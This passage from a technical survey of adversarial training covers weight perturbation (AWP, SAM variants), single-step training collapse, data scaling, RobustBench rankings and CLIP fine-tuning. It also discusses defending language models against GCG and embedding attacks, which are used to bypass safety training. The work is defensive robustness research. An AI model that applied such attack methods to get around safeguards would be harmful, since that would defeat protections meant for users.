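Another solution is to attack a language model's embeddings during training instead of searching over text. An embedding is the list of numbers the model first converts each token into. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) runs PGD on these embeddings. The attacked embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text, but the attack needs only ten steps. R2D2, an earlier method that trains with GCG, needs 128.5 times as many forward and backward passes for each adversarial example and 299 times as many for the whole training run.

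The training that uses less compute also protected models with 2 to 7 billion weights against attacks on real text, including GCG. The evidence is limited because Xhonneux and colleagues tested only 40 harmful requests, in part because the text attacks took so much compute. To save memory, they trained with LoRA and stored the weights in four bits each. A full-size weight perturbation would take up some of the memory this saved.

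AWP's extra pass would usually add little to the compute needed for training against GCG. In a late round of Howe and colleagues' training, with 64 attack steps on 500-token texts, it would add about 4% even if the program reuses stored results. In the first round, with eight steps, it would add about 25%, because the model trains on five times as many examples as are attacked in that round. With ten-step attacks on embeddings, the share would be close to the 9% for images.

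### Cheaper weight perturbations

Researchers have looked for ways to avoid SAM's extra pass. Becker and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same tasks. The table gives each method's training speed, relative to ordinary training, and its test accuracy on clean images, for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet.

| Method | Relative speed | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
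|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.00 | 81.5% | 67.0% |
| SAM | 0.52 | 84.2% | 69.1% |
| ESAM | 0.62 | 82.7% | 66.1% |
| MESA | 0.77 | 82.8% | 69.0% |
| LookSAM | 0.84 | 83.3% | 68.0% |
| Momentum-SAM | 0.99 | 83.2% | 69.1% |

ESAM perturbs only some of the weights and uses only some of the examples for the second pass. MESA compares the network's outputs with those from earlier weights. LookSAM computes a new perturbation only every few updates and reuses part of it in between.

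Momentum-SAM avoids the extra pass. Most optimisers already keep a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, and Momentum-SAM perturbs the weights in the opposite direction. This would normally lower the loss, but the last update has already moved the weights that way, and Becker and colleagues find that going further overshoots and raises the loss. The optimiser already stores the momentum, so the perturbation needs no extra memory.

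Momentum-SAM kept about two thirds of SAM's gain on CIFAR-100 and all of it on ImageNet, with almost no added computation. Given as much computing time as SAM on ImageNet, it reached 70.1% accuracy, one percentage point more than SAM. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ESAM as roughly halving SAM's computation, but in the speed measurements ESAM saved only about 16% of SAM's training time.

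Not all of these variants solve the memory problem. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that LookSAM still needs as much memory as SAM, because it computes full gradients whenever it perturbs the weights. SAMPa, which runs SAM's two steps in parallel, needs even more. In *Asynchronous Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Fast and Accurate Deep Learning*, Jo and Yun (2025) compute the perturbation on separate hardware, which can be a CPU. When they fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, training took only slightly longer than without SAM, and accuracy was comparable to SAM's. Their method takes less time than SAM but does not reduce computation, and it requires spare hardware.

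For LoRA fine-tuning, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-LoRA*, store the perturbation itself as a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

A single backward pass provides gradients for both corrections. Training updates $B_1A_1$ to reduce the loss and $B_2A_2$ to raise it, then discards $B_2A_2$. This takes about half as long as applying SAM to the LoRA matrices directly. It can also perturb the model in more directions, because SAM on $A$ and $B$ is largely confined to directions those matrices already span. Yuhang Liu and colleagues applied the method to language models with up to 14 billion weights. The perturbation is less exact than SAM's because it builds up over earlier batches instead of adapting fully to the current one.

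Some recent methods keep the second pass. The method of Jinping Wang and colleagues takes exactly two passes per update and improves the accuracy of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 from 83.4% with SAM to 84.9%. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, also keep SAM's extra pass, and their method took 2.39 hours where SAM took 2.35. They suggest why more steps uphill often do not help. SAM applies the gradient from the perturbed point to the original weights, and after several steps along a curved path, that gradient may no longer point from the original weights towards the worst nearby point. AWP applies its gradient in the same way, so this could also be why extra weight steps helped it so little.

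Most of these time savings would matter little for AWP in PGD-10 training. AWP's extra pass is one of 12, so a substitute that took no time would save at most 8% of the training time. With a single-step attack, it could save up to a third. The memory savings would be useful in either case, but the accuracies above come from training on clean images, and the substitutes may not prevent robust overfitting as well as AWP does.

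### Attacking only some of the images

Since PGD accounts for ten of the 11 passes, attacking fewer images should save far more than a cheaper weight perturbation. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack only a quarter of each batch. For each clean image, they compute the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. They then draw images at random with probabilities proportional to

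$$\frac{1}{|\text{margin}| + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An image with a margin of 0.1 has about 50 times the weight of one with a margin of 5. The network trains on the attacked quarter and also on clean versions of the whole batch.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and tested it with 40-step PGD:

| Images attacked during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
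|---|---|---|
| All | 78.7% | 38.0% |
| A quarter, near the boundary | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| A quarter, at random | 71.3% | 30.2% |

Choosing images near the boundary worked clearly better than choosing them at random. The method needs about four passes per update instead of 11, which should cut training time by more than 60%, but the measured time fell by only 22%, from 256 minutes to 199. Ye and colleagues describe this as "nearly" a twofold reduction. Fixed overhead and less efficient use of the hardware on small groups of images could explain why the reduction was smaller than expected.

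The robustness result also needs a stronger test. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack in their experimental setup but report only PGD accuracies. GAIRAT, which emphasizes images near the decision boundary, also did well against PGD but later proved weak against AutoAttack. Their baseline is weak too. Fully attacked training reached only 38.0% accuracy under PGD, whereas ResNet-18s in other studies exceeded 50% at the same perturbation limit.

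The result appears to conflict with the experiment by Yanyun Wang and colleagues, in which weakening the attack on images away from the boundary seriously harmed robustness. Random selection may partly explain the difference, because an image with a large margin still has some chance of being attacked in every epoch, whereas Yanyun Wang and colleagues weakened the attack on such images every time.

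### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Replacing PGD-10 with a single step reduces the number of passes from 11 to two. But it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses nearly all robustness to stronger attacks while still withstanding the single-step attack it trains on. In one run Pan describes, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within an epoch.

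The collapse is easy to miss because the usual measurements improve. In another run that Pan recorded in detail, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% as robustness disappeared, and apparent robust accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86%. Meanwhile, the cosine similarity between the directions of the single-step attack and PGD-10 fell from 0.82 to zero, so the network was effectively training on harmless changes. This is gradient masking that develops during training. The only warning was the cosine similarity, which declined over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

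Pan had found that a running average of the weights often stays robust during the collapse, and used this average as a safeguard. After every epoch, the program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the program resets the weights to their average. The threshold lies between the largest dip in healthy runs, 6.5 points, and the smallest at the start of a collapse, 9.6 points. In two otherwise identical runs, a threshold of eight points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of ten triggered the reset one epoch later and led to 7.9%.

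Pan combined the safeguard with a single-step method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. The table compares the combination's accuracy under AutoAttack with that of other methods. LIET was the strongest earlier single-step method on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single-step training | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
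| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| PGD training | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

Pan's method matched or slightly beat the best PGD results in about half the time. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest single-step methods that need only two passes. The speedup from using fewer passes is again smaller than expected, since going from 11 passes to two should make training more than five times as fast.

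The safeguard mattered only on CIFAR-10, where two of four runs collapsed without it and none of four did with it. Four successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The safeguard never triggered on the other two datasets, so the gains there come from the penalties. It can also miss a collapse, as in one run where accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared. All these networks were small ResNets, so it is unclear whether the method would be reliable in a long and expensive run on a large model.

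AWP would add slightly more compute to single-step training than Pan's penalties do, and it could miss the weight changes that cause the collapse.

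## Results with more data and with large pretrained models

The experiments behind AWP and GAIRAT mostly trained networks with 100 or 200 passes over the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Newer runs use hundreds of millions of synthetic images or start from models pretrained on far larger datasets. A method that mainly counteracts overfitting may help much less in these settings.

### Half a billion training images

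In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a WRN-94-16 (366 million weights) on 500 million CIFAR-10 images, counting repeats, with seven synthetic images for every real one. The network reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, three points higher under attack than the earlier network whose recipe they followed. The synthetic images came from a pool of 300 million, so the network saw each one only once or twice.

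The recipe combines mostly existing techniques. It uses TRADES with $\beta = 5$, PGD-10, slightly softened labels, weight averaging and a learning rate that rises and then falls. It does not include AWP or geometry-based weights.

To find out what limits robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues ran 238 training runs, varying the size of the network, the number of images and their quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. They then fitted a formula for the test loss, here the TRADES loss under a 40-step attack:

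$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects the third.

For the record network, with an FID of about 1.7, the terms are 0.06, 0.07 and 0.56. A separate fit converts loss to accuracy as $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, which gives about 73.5%. The measured accuracy is close, at 73.71%, even though the formula comes from runs with at most 100 million images.

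Most of the remaining loss is in the third term. With these generators, an infinitely large network trained on infinitely many images would still reach only about 84%. With perfect synthetic images the limit is about 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record run used. This limit is uncertain, because another formula they fitted has a lowest possible loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to about 87%.

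People may not do much better than 90% either. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network misclassified. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.5%. Some attacked images no longer fit their labels, such as a horse that now looked like a dog. The team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, classed 727 images as invalid, and excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%. Three colleagues are a very small sample, but the result suggests that part of the remaining error comes from the test rather than the network.

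### How much room this leaves for AWP

If AWP only did what more data does, it could at most remove the formula's second term, which is worth roughly five to six points of accuracy. It could add more if it also lowered the other terms, but no one can tell whether it does from runs without AWP.

Even a small gain in accuracy would make AWP worthwhile. It adds about 17% to the computation of TRADES, and according to the formula, using that computation for 17% more images instead would improve accuracy by only 0.2 points.

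The network could still overfit the 50,000 real photographs, since it saw each one about 1,250 times (62.5 million showings in total). Memorising them would do limited damage, because they made up only one in eight of the images in each batch.

In the smaller experiments with extra images, AWP and VIR-AT, a successor to GAIRAT, brought modest gains at best.

### The RobustBench leaderboard in 2026

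RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by the lowest robust accuracy reliably measured for each. In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network ranked first, with 73.71%. The leaderboard had almost stopped changing by then. Bunzel (2026) noted in *VanillaBench* in July that the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024.

The second-place entry shows why the ranking does not rely on AutoAttack alone. It adds MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, to the record network. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, an apparent gain of 1.6 points. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the record network's own score. Bunzel still gives 75.28% as the best result.

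The top five entries all derive from one recipe. The third, at 71.59%, is a smaller network from the same scaling study. The fifth, at 70.69%, is the earlier network whose recipe Bartoldson and colleagues followed, and the fourth, at 71.07%, is a version of that network with a modified architecture. Neither AWP nor geometry-based weighting is among the changes that separate these entries.

The original AWP and GAIRAT networks are much further down. AWP holds places 33 and 56, with 60.04% and 56.17%, and GAIRAT is 35th with 59.64%. It would be wrong to conclude that both methods have failed, because the entries differ in many other ways. RobustBench has several that use the same WRN-28-10 architecture:

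| Main ingredient | Extra training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RST | 500,000 real | 59.53% |
| RST with geometry-aware weights | 500,000 real | 59.64% |
| RST with AWP | 500,000 real | 60.04% |
| Entry from 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 60.73% |
| Entry from 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 63.38% |
| Entry from 2023 | 20 million synthetic | 67.31% |
| Entry from 2024, with a new form of the KL penalty | 20 million synthetic | 67.73% |

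The 2023 network used a fifth as many synthetic images as the larger 2021 run and was four points more robust. Better image generators probably explain much of that gain, but the training settings also changed. A half-point difference between AWP and plain RST is small compared with a gain of this size.

Comparing even closely matched networks can mislead. The third-placed network used the same amount of training computation as the fifth-placed one and was 0.9 points more robust, but it had 79 million weights instead of 267 million and trained on more images, so the difference can't be attributed to either change alone. RobustBench also lists an entry's architecture and extra data but not every part of its training, so a method that uses AWP internally may not be recognisable, and combinations nobody has tried have no entry. To learn whether AWP helps at this scale, someone would have to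 repeat one of the leading runs with AWP as the only change.

More data has also reduced the drop in clean accuracy, but not eliminated it. According to Bunzel, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the corresponding gap is 13 points.

### GRACE: weight perturbation in small adapters

*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) applies a modified form of AWP to a large pretrained model. Its method, GRACE, fine-tunes CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions and classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP handles unfamiliar kinds of pictures well but has almost no resistance to attack. In the paper's tests, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.4% to zero when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255. Fine-tuning on attacked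 images helps, but usually damages the general abilities that make CLIP useful.

GRACE leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and trains a LoRA correction $BA$. To save memory, it also builds the weight attack from two thin matrices, as Bi-LoRA does:

$$W = W_0 + BA + B_{\text{adv}}A_{\text{adv}}$$

The correction $BA$ has rank 64, and the perturbation $B_{\text{adv}}A_{\text{adv}}$ has rank 4 at most. For each batch, GRACE does the following:

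1. Compute the ordinary loss on the clean images.
2. Attack the images with PGD-10.
3. Adjust $B_{\text{adv}}$ and $A_{\text{adv}}$ in a few steps that raise the loss on the attacked images, within a fixed limit.
4. Compare the network's internal features for the clean images, for the attacked images and under the perturbed weights.
5. Update $B$ and $A$ to reduce a weighted sum of the clean loss, the loss from step 3 and a penalty on differences between the features.

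This is a form of AWP because it trains on attacked images at adversarially perturbed weights. Unlike the original, it keeps a separate loss on clean images at the unperturbed weights.

GRACE also gives more of the perturbation to sharper layers. Measuring the Hessian of such a large model would take too long, so Chopra and colleagues estimate each layer's curvature from the squares of its gradients and update the estimate every 1,000 steps. The perturbation's rank is highest in the sharpest fifth of the layers and low or zero in the flattest fifth. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the smallest model they tested, only the middle and later blocks received any perturbation, and the rank reached 4 only in the block with the highest curvature.

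The feature penalty is flawed because a small value does not guarantee that the features agree. The penalty is the volume of the solid that the three feature vectors span, which is close to zero whenever the vectors lie in one plane. If the weight perturbation leaves the features unchanged, two of the vectors are identical and the penalty vanishes, however far the attack has moved the third.

### What the GRACE ablation measures

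Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet using different parts of the method. The last two rows show earlier methods that train on attacked images, with small trainable add-ons to make the comparison fair. "Other data" covers altered versions of ImageNet and eight unrelated datasets, all tested without attacks.

| Training | ImageNet, clean | Other data, clean | Average adversarial accuracy |
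|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA only | 72.8% | 55.0% | 8.2% |
| Feature penalty | 72.0% | 56.5% | 8.6% |
| Weight perturbation, fixed ranks | 71.0% | 53.0% | 17.2% |
| Weight perturbation, adaptive ranks | 72.5% | 54.0% | 22.2% |
| GRACE (adaptive ranks and feature penalty) | 74.2% | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| TeCoA with LoRA | 60.0% | 45.0% | 22.5% |
| PMG-AFT with trainable prompts | 70.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |

The term behind the rise from 8.2% to 17.2% perturbs both the weights and the images, while LoRA alone trains only on clean images. Ordinary adversarial training therefore accounts for an unknown share of the nine-point gain, probably most of it, because TeCoA with LoRA reached 22.5% with input attacks alone. The strength of the input attack certainly matters. When Chopra and colleagues trained GRACE with a limit of 1/255 instead of 4/255, its accuracy on attacked ImageNet images fell from 25.4% to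 18.7%. The missing control is GRACE with the weight perturbation set to zero and everything else unchanged.

The adaptive ranks are better supported, since they added five points in a comparison where both runs used input attacks. The gain could still come from the total amount of perturbation rather than its placement, because the comparison does not hold the total fixed. Chopra and colleagues also do not report how much these figures vary between runs.

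"Average adversarial accuracy" is itself a misleading name. It averages four numbers, and only three of them involve an attack. The fourth is accuracy on unaltered photographs that people selected because classifiers find them difficult. The original CLIP scores 8.8% on this average although its accuracy under attack is practically zero. Leaving out the photographs changes the comparison with full PMG-AFT, which GRACE appears to beat by 2.9 points:

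| Model and method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Altered ImageNet, attacked | Eight other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, PMG-AFT | 58.2% | 26.8% | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| ViT-B/32, GRACE | 74.2% | 25.4% | 20.6% | 21.1% |
| ViT-B/16, PMG-AFT | 68.5% | 33.6% | 23.9% | 38.5% |
| ViT-B/16, GRACE | 82.3% | 32.4% | 26.0% | 41.4% |

On the ViT-B/32, PMG-AFT averages 22.6% on the attacked data and GRACE averages 22.4%. On the ViT-B/16, which divides images into smaller patches, GRACE leads by 1.3 points. GRACE's main advantage is its clean accuracy, which is 14 to 16 points higher on ImageNet. The weight perturbation may contribute to this, but so may the separate clean loss and the LoRA correction, which keeps the network close to its original weights.

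Another limitation is that Chopra and colleagues used only APGD-CE, the part of AutoAttack that had failed to expose GAIRAT's weakness. Nothing suggests that GRACE has the same weakness, but APGD-CE could not have detected it.

Chopra and colleagues attribute GRACE's results to its flat loss landscape. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 3.5 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6 after GRACE. But it was 1.8 after TeCoA, which does not perturb the weights, so input attacks alone can produce most of the flattening. They also argue that weight perturbation simulates unfamiliar data, because both shift CLIP's features by similar distances. The ablation suggests otherwise, since both versions of the weight perturbation lowered accuracy on other data, while the feature penalty raised it.

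The claim that GRACE trains 1.4 times faster than earlier adversarial methods appears only in a plot caption, without the underlying times. The weight attack cannot explain the speedup, since it adds passes to a PGD-10 run. The speedup might come from training small adapters instead of the whole network, in which case other methods could get the same speedup with adapters.

### Stopping short of the boundary in text

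"Geometry-aware" training for language models is a different method from GAIRAT. In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) work with text classifiers such as BERT, an early pretrained language model with about 110 million weights. The usual attack on such a classifier replaces words with similar ones until the prediction changes. Zhu and colleagues run this attack and then restore the last word it changed, so that the classifier is right again. The sentence now lies just inside the decision boundary, because one more substitution would fool the classifier.

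They call these sentences friendly, after friendly adversarial training (FAT). FAT stops at or slightly beyond the boundary, whereas this method stops before it. This method also has no equivalent of $\kappa$ and weights all examples equally.

A preliminary experiment in classifying film reviews as positive or negative motivated the design. A BERT model trained only on fully attacked reviews learned them almost perfectly but classified just 15% of normal test reviews correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model had learned something systematically wrong. Presumably the attack fills positive reviews with cues that BERT associates with negative ones, and a model trained only on attacked reviews learns to treat those cues as positive. Restoring one word in each training review raised accuracy to about 93%.

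The full method adds the friendly sentences to the original data. It then attacks the embeddings of both and trains on the results together with the clean text. Zhu and colleagues tested it on short reviews (SST-2) and long ones (IMDb) against TextFooler, a word-substitution attack:

| Training | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | IMDb, clean | IMDb, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.4% | 32.8% | 91.2% | 30.7% |
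| 30-step embedding attack | 93.4% | 45.6% | 92.3% | 49.8% |
| Friendly sentences, one-step attack | 92.8% | 45.8% | 91.8% | 58.3% |
| Friendly sentences, 30-step attack | 92.7% | 52.5% | 92.4% | 59.0% |

A single step with friendly sentences matched 30 steps without them on SST-2 and did much better on IMDb. Generating the sentences takes extra work, but only once per dataset.

Stopping short of the boundary explains only part of the gain. Against TextBugger, another attack on text, 30-step training reached 47.4% accuracy on SST-2. Adding fully attacked sentences raised this to 51.5%, and restoring the last word raised it to 53.8%. The SST-2 test set has 872 sentences, so the last difference is only slightly larger than one standard error. Restoring the word more clearly improved clean accuracy, from 90.9% to 92.7%.

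The method also has a weakness that GAIRAT avoids by recounting $\kappa$ throughout training. Its friendly sentences stay fixed while the decision boundary moves, so sentences that were close to the boundary at the start may be far from it later. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, but chose fixed sentences because repeating the word search throughout training would take too long.

### Which language-model methods count as AWP

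Larger models are not reliably more robust. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia classifiers of different sizes without adversarial training and attacked them with GCG. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Large models therefore still need some form of adversarial training, and several methods apply worst-case changes to different parts of the model.

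A method counts as AWP if it attacks the inputs and also trains at weights that a shared, worst-case change has made worse. Most adversarial training for language models does only the first:

| Method | What it changes for the worse | Attacks inputs? | Is it AWP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues (2025) | Tokens | Yes | No |
| Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) | Embeddings | Yes | No |
| Latent adversarial training | Hidden activations | Indirectly | No |
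| Bi-LoRA (2025) | Weights, through thin matrices | No | No, it is a form of SAM |
| GRACE (2026) | Images, and weights through thin matrices | Yes | Yes, for an image and text model |

Latent adversarial training seems to lie halfway between an input attack and a weight attack, because it changes the signals inside the network instead of the text. If a layer receives a signal $h$ and the attack adds $u$ to its output $Wh$, some weight change $V$ has the same effect, just as for an attack on the input:

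$$V = \frac{u\,h^{\top}}{\|h\|^2}, \qquad (W+V)\,h = Wh + u$$

But latent adversarial training can choose a new $u$ for every text, whereas AWP has to use the same $V$ for the whole batch. The latent attack would amount to a weight perturbation only if it had to add the same $u$ everywhere. It would then be changing the layer's bias, the constant that many layers add to their output.

The matrix $V$ above has rank 1, and a perturbation of rank 4 can produce freely chosen changes for at most four independent signals. GRACE trains on batches of 256 images, each of which sends many signals through every layer. The low rank saves memory, but it makes GRACE's weight attack much more restricted than the original AWP, which can change a layer's weights in any direction.

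Combining Bi-LoRA with the embedding attack of Xhonneux and colleagues could give a low-memory version of AWP for a language model. A useful test would compare the combination with the embedding attack alone, at the same total computation, and measure both against attacks on real text.
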